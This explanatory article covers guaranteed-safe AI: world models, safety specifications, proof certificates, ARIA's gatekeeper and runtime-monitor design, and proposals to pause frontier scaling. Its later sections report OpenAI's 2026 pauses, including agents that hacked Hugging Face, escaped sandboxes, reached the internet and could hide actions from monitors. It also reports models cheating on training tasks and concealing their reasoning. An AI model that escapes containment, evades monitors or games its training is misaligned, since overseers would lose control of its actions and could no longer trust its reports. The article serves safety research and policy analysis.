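# Guaranteed-safe AI with verified world models as a condition for resuming the scaling of frontier AI

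## What is guaranteed-safe AI, and how does it produce a guarantee?

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which an AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee about the harm it can do. The guarantee rests on a checked argument that, relative to an explicit mathematical model of the world in which the system acts, the probability of a defined kind of harm stays below a stated limit. Researchers have developed the idea mainly as a way to decide which AI systems people may deploy. If governments or companies halted or slowed the training of the most capable AI systems, a proof of safety might also serve as evidence for deciding whether training may continue.

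Developers train a neural network by adjusting its internal parameters until it performs well on large amounts of data and many tasks. Scaling means training larger networks with more computing power and more data, which has so far tended to produce more capable systems. A frontier training run produces a model at least as capable as the strongest existing ones. A halt would stop these runs, and a resumption condition is the evidence developers would have to provide before restarting them.

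### Testing a system and proving something about it

Developers mostly rely on tests to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes the two usual kinds. In an evaluation, the evaluator fixes a finite set of questions, samples the model's answers and estimates how often they are unsafe, and the developer releases the model if the rate is low enough. In red-teaming, skilled users try to provoke the worst output they can, and the developer releases the model if they find nothing unsafe. Both methods can reveal problems, but they do little to show that a model has none, because a later user can write a prompt unlike any in the test set or build the model into a larger program that calls it repeatedly, and nobody can try all such programs in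 advance.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) is the position paper that defined guaranteed-safe AI. Its 17 authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper gives examples of how testing can miss unsafe behaviour. Testers examined ChatGPT for several months, but users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a backdoor in a model that testers have no practical way of finding unless they know the trigger. And a model that picks up on features peculiar to the test environment might behave well there and badly elsewhere.

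Tests can still provide a numerical estimate of how often a system fails. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a human having to step in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This inference is rough, because a car with exactly that failure rate would still have a 37 per cent chance of driving a million miles without an intervention. It also holds only while later driving conditions resemble those of the test. Dalrymple, Skalse and their co-authors note that they might not, because human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them.

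Dalrymple would prefer a statement about every case: for every starting condition in an infinite family of plausible ones, the expected rate of unsafe outcomes is at most p per cent. Mathematicians often prove things about infinitely many cases without checking each one. For example, the sum of two even numbers is always even, because the numbers can be written as 2a and 2b, and their sum is 2(a + b). But a proof concerns mathematical objects, so someone must first describe the AI system, its surroundings and the meaning of "unsafe" in mathematical terms. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), formal verification gives a complete guarantee under stated assumptions, but with current methods it cannot give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems.

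Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridge building as a precedent. About a quarter of bridges from the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. The analogy is fair but limited, because an AI system that talks to millions of people operates in a much messier environment than the loads and materials bridge engineers had to build a theory about.

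### The definition and its three components

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* defines a guaranteed-safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee produced jointly by a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable, usually with an upper limit on the probability of harm. The verifier is a procedure that establishes whether the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The system includes the AI agent and any surrounding hardware and other software.

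The definition then adds three criteria:

1. The specification encodes society's risk criteria, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
2. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification with respect to the world model. This may be a formal proof, a bound on a probability, or a comparable assurance.
3. The world model covers all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of overstating them.

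Guaranteed-safe AI needs a world model because, without one, a proof can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs. Such a proof can show, for example, that small changes to a picture never change how a classifier labels it. But whether a piece of advice or an instruction to a power station hurts anyone depends on its effects on the world, and a proof about those effects needs a mathematical account of them.

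In machine learning, "world model" often refers more loosely to a network that has learned to predict the consequences of actions. Such a network does not necessarily qualify as a world model in guaranteed-safe AI. Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of learned world models, that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for bringing the two senses together in learned models that people can also analyse formally. In guaranteed-safe AI, the world model is separate from any internal model of the world the AI system may have. The AI can therefore remain a black box, as long as the verifier can establish what follows from its outputs.

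Dalrymple and colleagues restate the definition formally in an appendix. A policy is the rule the system uses to pick its next action, based on what it has observed and done so far. The world model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification takes a policy and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1, such as a probability of harm. The verifier computes or estimates that number and may return a range. If the result lies in a permissible set, the system is guaranteed safe.

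The world model returns a set of distributions rather than one because modellers cannot sensibly assign probabilities to some unknowns. For example, a modeller may have no idea how likely an operator is to ignore an alarm. Nondeterminism means listing the possibilities without attaching probabilities, so the proof must hold for all of them. The paper uses it mainly for human behaviour, which nobody can model both legibly and accurately.

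The third criterion, full coverage, is not expressed in these symbols, which only relate mathematical objects to one another. Full coverage depends on how well the model matches the world, and no proof inside the model can establish that. The problem of world-model adequacy is whether the model covers every route to harm that matters, accurately enough for the proof to hold in reality.

How hard the world model is to build depends heavily on the task. One of the paper's examples is an AI that translates programs from C into Rust. The specification is that the old and new programs behave equivalently and that the new one lacks certain classes of security hole. The world model consists of constraints on the program's inputs, which a competent engineer could write down, and a list of what an attacker can do. Another example is an AI that diagnoses patients. Its world model covers the human body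 and environmental causes of disease, and nobody has a complete model of the body.

Dalrymple, Skalse and their co-authors argue that getting the world model right may still be easier than understanding the AI itself. The rules of chess are far simpler than any strategy for playing it well. Similarly, a legible account of a domain may be simpler than a legible version of a system that performs well in it. They call this an empirical question whose answer may vary by domain.

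### Scales of strength

Implementations can differ greatly in rigour, so the paper ranks the approaches to each component on a separate scale, by how much safety they would give if they worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in training data and design | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Black-box simulator from machine learning | Human judges go by intuition and preference | Ad hoc tests |
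| 2 | Machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test against human-made models | Natural language, which a black-box AI interprets | Standardised tests |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | Test templates with randomised content |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | Logic at the top level, with neural components standing for human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failure |
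| 5 | None; the specification must hold in all possible worlds | AI-written parts, all of which humans have audited | The same search, using the system's internal states as well |
| 6 | – | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | Probabilistic inference that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | – | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | Level 6 combined with the search of level 5 |
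| 8 | – | – | Level 7, plus a formula for how much remains uncovered at a given time |
| 9 | – | – | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9, with a proof short enough for humans to read and check |

Dalrymple and colleagues state that a strong guarantee requires a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. Levels 1 to 5 are forms of testing. At levels 6 and 7, the verifier's estimate would converge to the correct value in the limit, but nobody can say how wrong it is at any given time, so it would be of little help to a regulator who had to decide by a fixed date whether a system may run.

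ARIA's own standard was slightly lower. In a revised version of the programme's thesis, Dalrymple counts verifier levels 7 to 9 as guaranteed-safe methods. This includes estimates that are only asymptotically correct, provided they are accompanied by a search for the worst case. He aims for levels 2 to 4 on world models.

The paper is more flexible about world models and specifications. Some approaches may or may not qualify, depending on details not yet settled, and one system can mix levels. An engineer might require level 5 for a sensor, which should work correctly whatever kind of world it is in, and accept a much lower level for the system's interactions with society. Hand-built models exist for aircraft controllers and parts of self-driving cars. For anything that interacts with human users, the economy or an ecosystem, an AI would probably have to draft the model, and the level would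 then depend largely on how thoroughly people audit it.

### Reading a specification

The ARIA thesis contains an example of what a specification might look like. In words, the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing must stay below 1 in 10,000. In symbols:

E_{ω∼Ω} ( ∃ v:V  Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ AIController)(ω)) ∧ ¬ Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ DoNothing)(ω)) ) < 10⁻⁴

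Take the pieces from the inside out.

- **ω ∼ Ω.** Ω stands for the possible ways in which all the unknowns could turn out: weather, equipment faults, what people happen to do. ω is one complete way of settling them, at random.
- **WorldModel(S ↦ AIController)(ω).** The world model has an empty slot, S, for whatever is in control. Put the AI controller in the slot, settle the unknowns as in ω, and the model yields one course of events.
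- **WorldModel(S ↦ DoNothing)(ω).** The same unknowns, settled the same way, with a controller that does nothing.
- **Harmed(v)(…).** True if the individual v comes to harm in that course of events, and false otherwise.
- **∃ v:V.** There is at least one individual v in the population V for whom what follows is true.
- **∧ ¬.** "And not". The individual comes to harm under the AI and does not come to harm under inaction.
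- **E.** The average over all the random draws. If a statement scores 1 when true and 0 when false, its average score is its probability.
- **< 10⁻⁴.** That probability must be below 0.0001.

Suppose the AI controls a power grid. In one draw, a storm brings down a line and a patient on a ventilator dies whether or not the AI acts, so the draw scores 0. In another, a patient dies in a blackout that the AI's instructions caused and inaction would have avoided, so the draw scores 1.

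Small choices in the notation have moral consequences. Because the formula requires only that some v exists, a draw with one victim and a draw with a million victims both score 1. People whom the AI saves do not offset people whom it harms. A harm that the AI could have prevented but did not scores 0. The limit also applies to a single deployment, so a thousand separate deployments, each just inside it, could together bring the chance of at least one harmful event to nearly one in ten. These consequences show why the definition's first criterion leaves such choices to public deliberation, though they do not make the example a bad specification.

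The modeller must still supply a definition of "harmed" and a way to handle unknowns without probabilities. Under the thesis, people would write the definition in the same language as the world model. Because nobody can average over unknowns without probabilities, Dalrymple proposes an adversarial search in which the verifier assumes the worst value each could take.

### One certificate in full

A certificate is a mathematical object that makes a claim easy to check, even if the certificate itself was hard to find. The toy example below is small enough to work through completely.

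In a simple example, a tank's pressure moves by one unit every minute, up with probability 0.4 and down with probability 0.6. The pressure starts at 0, its normal level, and the tank bursts if it reaches +20. These two sentences are the whole world model. The specification is an upper limit on the probability that the tank ever bursts. There is no time limit, so no finite set of simulations covers everything the tank might do.

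The function B(x) = 1.5^(x−20), where x is the current pressure, is positive everywhere. It equals 1 at the bursting point and shrinks by a third with each step down in pressure, so it is tiny at the start.

What happens to B, on average, in one minute? With probability 0.4 the pressure rises and B is multiplied by 1.5. With probability 0.6 the pressure falls and B is divided by 1.5. The expected new value is therefore

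0.4 × 1.5 × B(x) + 0.6 × B(x) / 1.5 = (0.6 + 0.4) × B(x) = B(x).

From any pressure, the expected value of B after one step equals its present value. The argument works as long as the expected value is no higher than the present value. Mathematicians call a quantity with that property a supermartingale.

Next, watch the tank until it bursts or until n minutes have passed, whichever comes first, and then stop the clock. Since B never rises on average in any single minute, its expected value when the clock stops is at most its value at the start, B(0). Let P be the probability that the tank has burst by then. In the runs where it burst, B ends at 1. In all the other runs B ends somewhere above 0. So the expected final value is at least P × 1, and it follows that

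P ≤ B(0) = 1.5^(−20) ≈ 0.0003,

or about 1 in 3,300. The number n appears nowhere in the bound. It holds for an hour and for a thousand years, and hence for the probability that the tank ever bursts.

By contrast, someone who tested the tank by simulating it 1,000 times would have about a 74 per cent chance of seeing no burst, and would still not know whether the risk was 1 in 3,000 or 1 in 30,000. The certificate settles that question and also shows that this tank would fail a limit of 1 in 10,000 like ARIA's. To meet that limit, an engineer would have to strengthen the tank until it burst only at +23, where the bound drops to about 0.00009.

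### Why an untrusted AI may do the search

In this case, the 1.5 comes from a little algebra. For a function of the form c^(x−20), the requirement that it never rise on average becomes 0.4c + 0.6/c ≤ 1, which is true for every c from 1 to 1.5. The largest value, 1.5, gives the tightest bound.

A power grid controlled by a neural network has thousands of quantities that affect one another, and no such formula is obvious. Someone has to search an enormous space of functions for one that works, and modern methods often do this by training a second neural network to serve as B. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of ARIA's thesis (May 2026), describes these neural certificates as suited to systems where writing the function by hand is hopeless but training one is feasible. The first version of the thesis lists barrier certificates and reach-avoid supermartingales among the kinds of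 certificate its proof language should support, and the tank's B is a simple certificate related to both.

The check is the same no matter how B was found. The checker confirms that B is never negative, that it is at least 1 wherever the system is unsafe, and that its expected value does not increase from any safe state. It then evaluates B at the starting state.

If the AI doing the search is careless or even malicious, it can waste time or produce a weak bound, but it can't get a false bound past a correct checker. Suppose it proposes 1.6 instead of 1.5. The bound would then be 1.6^(−20), or about 0.00008, which would put the tank under ARIA's limit. The checker computes 0.4 × 1.6 + 0.6 / 1.6 = 1.015 and rejects the certificate because the sum is more than 1. If the AI then proposes 1.2, the sum is 0.98 and the certificate passes, but the resulting bound of 0.026, though true, is much too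 weak to be useful.

So people need to trust the checker rather than the AI, and the checker can be small. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to a needle in a haystack, where recognising the needle is much easier than finding it, and note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a formal proof. They therefore regard level 9 as sufficient for formal proofs, since humans need to understand the checker but not the proof. The tank example makes the method look somewhat easier than it is, because one line of arithmetic covers every state. With a neural certificate, the checker has to establish the same inequality across a continuous region with many dimensions, and Ammann claims only that this takes far less work than the search.

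This arrangement is attractive to parties who distrust each other because a government could check a rival's certificate without trusting the rival. Some nuclear treaties became possible in a similar way, because each side could verify the other's conduct. The government would still need separate evidence that the certificate belongs to the system that is actually running, which Ammann lists among the programme's open problems.

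The check establishes only that the claim holds in the model. The tank's certificate remains valid as long as the chance of an upward step is at most 0.4, even if that chance is nondeterministic, changing from minute to minute or set by an adversary, because every lower value makes B fall on average. Its guarantee does not extend above 0.4. If the true chance were 0.45, the tank would burst with a probability of about 1.8 per cent, some sixty times the bound, and the certificate would still pass every check against the model.

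### The gatekeeper workflow

ARIA's original plan combined these pieces in an arrangement it called a gatekeeper, under which an AI system goes into use only if its certificate passes the checker. Developers start with a frontier model that has already been through pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. They make several copies and adapt each to a different job.

Some copies help to write the world model and the specification. They read scientific papers, extract data from spreadsheets and charts, and answer scientists' questions. One of them works with the people whom the system will affect, turning their agreements about risks and benefits into quantitative limits. The copies submit their work as patches, small proposed changes to a shared, version-controlled body of models and specifications. Humans must audit every patch before accepting it, because the proof assumes that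 the world model is true. The modelling language therefore has to be readable by people as well as precise enough for proofs. Dalrymple would limit the AIs on this side to roughly human-level ability, which makes sense because only the human reviewers can catch their mistakes before the guarantee depends on them.

On the other side of the workflow, the plan allows AIs that may be strongly superhuman. Developers train one copy to do the actual work, such as running the grid. They also train it for verifiability, favouring versions that are easier to prove things about. Another copy searches for a certificate that the system meets the specification. If the search finds a situation in which the system fails to meet it, that counterexample goes back into training as new data.

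A proof checker, a program that humans have formally verified, then checks the certificate. If the check fails, the loop continues. If it succeeds, the stakeholders must still decide whether the system's benefits justify running it, because the proof shows only that the risk is below the limit. The system goes into use only if they approve it.

The plan has two safeguards for when the AI is in use. The first is a runtime monitor, which compares incoming observations with the world model, especially the parts the proof depends on. For example, if the tank's pressure rose in half of the last thousand minutes, the monitor should flag that the model's figure of 0.4 is wrong and that the certificate no longer guarantees much. The second is a backup controller, which does little except keep things safe. It is needed because switching the AI off is itself dangerous in many settings, such as when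 the AI is controlling a moving car.

Before each action by the main AI, a fast verifier checks that the backup controller would still very likely be able to bring the system into a safe state afterward. If the check passes, the action goes ahead. If it fails or runs out of time, the backup takes over. The previous step's check has already established that the backup can very likely recover from the current state, so the guarantee for the whole run follows by induction. Dalrymple expects the backup to perform its task less well than the main AI, but with stronger guarantees over a wider range of situations.

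A developer can also make the proof easier by certifying a system only for a fixed period, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. At the end of the period, the system shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. The world model then has to be accurate for a week, say, rather than indefinitely. ARIA has since moved away from the gatekeeper as its main aim, and Ammann now considers timely international agreement on such a workflow less likely. Certificates, human audit of specifications and runtime monitoring remain in the programme.

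## Who has proposed that scaling should wait for proof of safety, and what would they accept?

ARIA's gatekeeper plan set a condition for deploying one AI system. Several researchers and campaign groups want an earlier condition, on training the most capable models, so that scaling waits until someone has shown it is safe. They differ widely on what evidence would be enough, and few ask for anything like a mathematical proof. OpenAI relied on other evidence when it paused and restarted its own training in 2026.

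### Proposals that ask for a number

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that, above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate that their systems are safe, with evidence that justifies high confidence. They want standards at least as strict as those for aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices. They leave the threshold open but refer to the AI Safety Levels defined by the company Anthropic. They expect guarantees based on a world model to be necessary from level 3 upward, where a system substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse or shows some low-level autonomy. This standard applies to individual systems, so a government that wanted to end a general halt would still have to decide how to apply it to training.

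Society would decide how much risk to accept. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using a societal risk curve, which sets a maximum yearly frequency for harmful events of each size. For example, a government might tolerate an accident that kills ten people once in a thousand years, but one that kills ten thousand only once in a hundred million years. This would fix a weakness in ARIA's sample specification, which gave one death and a million deaths the same score.

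The paper calls for a positive safety case with quantifiable guarantees, which a developer could build from experiments, theory or both. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It can include a formal proof, but it can also rest entirely on tests, operating records and engineering judgement.

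A safety case can use fault trees, a standard tool of safety engineering, to bound a system's failure rate without a proof about the whole system. If two components each fail at most once in 100 uses, and they fail independently, then both fail at most once in 10,000. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that developers could apply this to several models that all screen for malicious inputs. The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, and models trained on similar data may well miss the same inputs.

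In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay last revised in 2025, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023) ties the idea to limits on training. He proposes that governments cap the total computation behind any AI model's output at 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary arithmetic steps a chip performs. A second cap would limit running models to 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Both caps are meant to rule out superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. Governments could adjust them. Aguirre concedes that computation is an imperfect proxy for capability, but officials can measure it, and it requires expensive chips that only a handful of companies make.

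In the essay's chapter *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre proposes licences for the general-purpose systems that the caps would still allow. Regulators would license development and deployment on the basis of safety cases and independent audits. Developers of weak systems might only have to notify the regulator, while developers of top-tier systems would have to provide quantitative guarantees of safety, security and controllability before development. Aguirre thinks these guarantees should come first because a company that has spent a great deal on a system will be under enormous pressure to use it, and because someone may leak or steal it.

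In another chapter, *Engineering the future*, Aguirre defines a guarantee as a numerical probability that something will happen, together with a reason to believe the number. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish figures like the mean time between failures. Aguirre hopes that formal proof will supply the reason, for instance a proof that a human can always shut the system down. He admits that people can now prove only simple properties of quite short programs. He expects AI-powered proof software to make such proofs possible for much more complex programs, such as the wrappers around an AI, and perhaps for AI itself.

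Of these proposals, Aguirre's top tier comes closest to making guaranteed-safe AI a condition for scaling. To enforce it, he describes chips that could carry a meter permitting a fixed amount of training, after which the developer would need new permission. If each permission covered only a small amount of training, a regulator could stop a run midway by withholding the next one.

Because regulation takes time, Aguirre would start with liability. A company that built a highly capable, general and autonomous system would have to pay for any harm the system caused, even if nobody could show the company was at fault. The company could escape this liability by making a successful safety case. A judge could also order it to stop training that endangered the public. Courts would then have to assess safety cases well before any specialised agency existed, which seems a lot to ask of them.

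### Consensus among scientists

The restriction with the widest public support could be lifted without proof of safety. The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be built "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, more than 50,000 people had signed it, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time.

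A formal guarantee could help bring about such a consensus, but it would be neither necessary nor sufficient. Scientists might agree based on other evidence. They might also accept every step of a proof and still disagree about whether its world model covers the important ways harm could occur. A proof alone cannot secure public buy-in, since people may reject superintelligence for reasons other than safety, such as the loss of their jobs.

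The wording allows people who disagree about the technology to sign the same statement, and it does not tie the prohibition to one research method that might fail. But the signatories do not specify how large a majority is needed, which scientists count or who would declare a consensus, so a developer who wanted to meet the condition would not know what to work towards.

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty with a similar aim in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). They build on an earlier proposal by Hausenloy and colleagues for an international organisation to oversee a moratorium on AI development above a certain amount of computing power. The restriction would last until experts and policymakers are confident that people can develop and deploy more powerful systems safely. Confidence is a looser test than consensus, and policymakers would help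 judge whether it has been met.

### Guarantees without a definition

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) would allow the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 (released by OpenAI in 2023) only "if their safety can be guaranteed". A system falls under the rule if it has more than 10¹² parameters, if its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or if its developers expect it to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. The FLOP limit is a hundredth of Aguirre's cap. PauseAI (2025) later replaced GPT-4 in the headline demand with "the most powerful general AI systems".

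PauseAI wants an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to approve large training runs and, separately, deployments. Before deployment, independent red-teamers and evaluators should find no dangerous capabilities, though PauseAI adds that evaluations alone are not enough. For training, it does not explain what would count as a guarantee of safety. It gives no probability, no property that a developer should prove and no method, so a regulator could demand formal proof or accept a good safety case. PauseAI does acknowledge, where others tend to avoid the issue, that making such systems safe may be impossible, in which case it would never allow their training.

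Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of human extinction from AI, propose halting progress towards superintelligence until AI development can proceed without certain catastrophic risks. Under the plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training, track AI chips and prohibit dangerous research. People would keep access to current, safe applications.

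Taken literally, "without these risks" is a stricter condition than any bound on a probability, although the drafters presumably have an acceptably low risk in mind. The risks they list include geopolitical instability, malicious use, and AI systems with the wrong goals, so a certificate for one AI system could not show that all of them were gone. In a talk on the treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher said that researchers might need a lot of time to learn how to develop AI safely, and that some rival plans would give them only a couple of months.

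The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that, by contrast, would let AI development continue by default. Development would pause if AI safety institutes, the government bodies set up to test AI, determined that the risks had become unacceptable.

This choice of default may matter more than the exact standard of proof. If nobody can show whether a planned training run is safe or dangerous, PauseAI's rule would block it and the conditional treaty would allow it. Given present knowledge, many frontier runs are in roughly this position, so the party with the burden of proof would usually lose. People who think a mistake could be irreversible want developers to carry the burden. Those who worry more about delaying useful technology, or about a rival state ignoring the rule, have reason to prefer the conditional version.

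| Proposal | What it restricts | What would lift or avert the restriction | Strength of evidence | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple and colleagues | AI systems above an open threshold of risk or capability | A quantitative guarantee from the developer, based on a world model for the most capable systems | High confidence, at a level of risk that society sets | Left open |
| Aguirre, top licensing tier | Development and deployment of the most capable general systems | Quantitative guarantees of safety, security and controllability | A number and a reason to believe it, ideally a formal proof | Regulators, with independent auditors |
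| Statement on Superintelligence (Future of Life Institute) | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | "Broad" consensus, "strong" buy-in | Scientists and the public, with no stated procedure |
| *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* | AI development above a computing limit | Confidence that more powerful systems can be safe | Left to judgement | Experts and policymakers |
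| PauseAI | Training of general systems beyond GPT-4 | Guaranteed safety, and democratic control | "Guaranteed", without a definition | An international agency |
| Scher and colleagues | Large-scale training and dangerous AI research | Development can proceed without catastrophic risks | Absence of the risks, taken literally | A coalition led by the US and China would run the limits |
| Existential Risk Observatory | AI development, but only once a pause begins | No finding of unacceptable risk | Left to judgement | AI safety institutes |

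### How OpenAI's pauses ended

OpenAI paused parts of its work several times in 2026, which gives some evidence of what a leading developer accepts as grounds for resuming. In July it reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had paused internal access to a model for long-running tasks after the model failed in ways its evaluations had missed. OpenAI built new evaluations from these failures, trained the model further, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and gave users more visibility and control. It then restored limited access. The episode supports the complaint that tests miss unsafe behaviour, and OpenAI's remedy relied partly on more tests, designed to catch failures it had already seen.

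A larger interruption followed in the same month, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, then examined each workload before letting it resume. For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success) on the latest models it meant to deploy. During the pause, it tightened security in its research environments, tested them by attacking them, and extended its monitoring.

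OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold for longer. It wanted to do smaller training runs first, check its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that the model behaves as its developers intend. It did not give a figure for how much evidence would be enough. OpenAI later reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it started the run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the hold.

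In OpenAI's new monitoring system, a small detector inspects the model's internal activity at every token, the unit of text a model produces at each step, and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the alert indicates a breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors.

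This system looks for signs of misconduct, and an agent could keep working for some time before anyone stopped it. Unlike the runtime monitor in ARIA's plan, the system has no proof whose assumptions it could check.

The clearest case of a halt and restart began in September, when OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access during training. To test its defences, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their sandboxes, the restricted environments in which it runs models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's findings that the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services. They escaped, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across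 barriers that should have isolated them. OpenAI patched the flaws, tightened network restrictions, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October.

OpenAI's main positive claim was that it had found no way onto the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors. This claim only reports the result of a search, and it doesn't rule out routes that are harder to exploit. On the verifier scale of Dalrymple and colleagues, an automated search for failures is level 4, and they require at least level 8 for a strong guarantee. The many flaws the agents found are also ambiguous evidence. OpenAI fixed them, which made the environment safer, but a system that had so many unknown flaws may well have more.

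Outside checking was limited. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports on a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. Earlier in the year, they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

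OpenAI presented no formal guarantee for any of these restarts. It had no explicit world model and set no limit on the probability of harm. But the kind of proof Aguirre wants was not available, and OpenAI was asking only whether its research environment would contain its models during training, not whether they are safe in general.

Anthropic's interruptions are not a counterexample. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. It later delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision it said it made independently of any safety incidents, according to InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,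 called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The evaluators could give outsiders a better view of a restart than METR and Redwood had, but Amodei's three steps do not include a formal proof.

### Safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, during that month's pause, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that "structured safety documentation should be required" before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It doubts that developers can yet make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

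The guidelines cover three technical safeguards. The developer should clean up the training tasks so that the model is not rewarded for cheating, and should track whether it recognises when it is being tested. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines also provide for thresholds that block a run when this tracking raises concern. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, since a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide what it is doing. For containment, the developer should repeatedly attack its own sandboxes with partly trained versions of the model and keep tamper-proof records of the agents' activity. For monitoring, a run should pause automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

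OpenAI also sets out who judges the safety case. According to 卜's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a member of another team looks for weaknesses in the case and writes a dissent report with an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. Auditors should have enough access to check the claims, and the developer needs a plan for pausing all affected runs at once if a new problem undermines the safety case.

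Giving each reviewer a veto makes it harder for one enthusiastic executive to push a run through, and the dissent report makes someone responsible for finding fault. But the people with vetoes work for the company that wants to train the model, and OpenAI complains that caution puts it at a competitive disadvantage. Aguirre's regulators and PauseAI's agency would at least be outside the company. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, which is almost the reverse of the gatekeeper plan.

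By November, OpenAI had begun to apply the idea. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. During training, the company relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring because it cannot yet count on the model's alignment to prevent harm. It now conducts frontier training without live internet access.

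The layers back one another up, but their combined failure rate isn't just the product of their individual rates, as in a simple fault tree, because they may not fail independently. A capable agent that breaks out of its sandbox may also be able to interfere with the monitor. This worry is not just theoretical, since METR and Redwood found a vulnerability that could have hidden agents' actions.

### Shared limits on capability

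OpenAI's leaders then went beyond rules for their own company and made a proposal for the whole industry. On 22 November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for limits that developers would agree not to cross until "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior achieves a certain concrete milestone", quoted in Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. He warned that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027 and outpace researchers' ability to monitor it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the proposal and wanted developers to establish shared ways of probing each other's safety cases for weaknesses.

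Pachocki would define the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model assigns probability pᵢ to each token that actually comes next, its perplexity over N tokens is

exp( −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ ).

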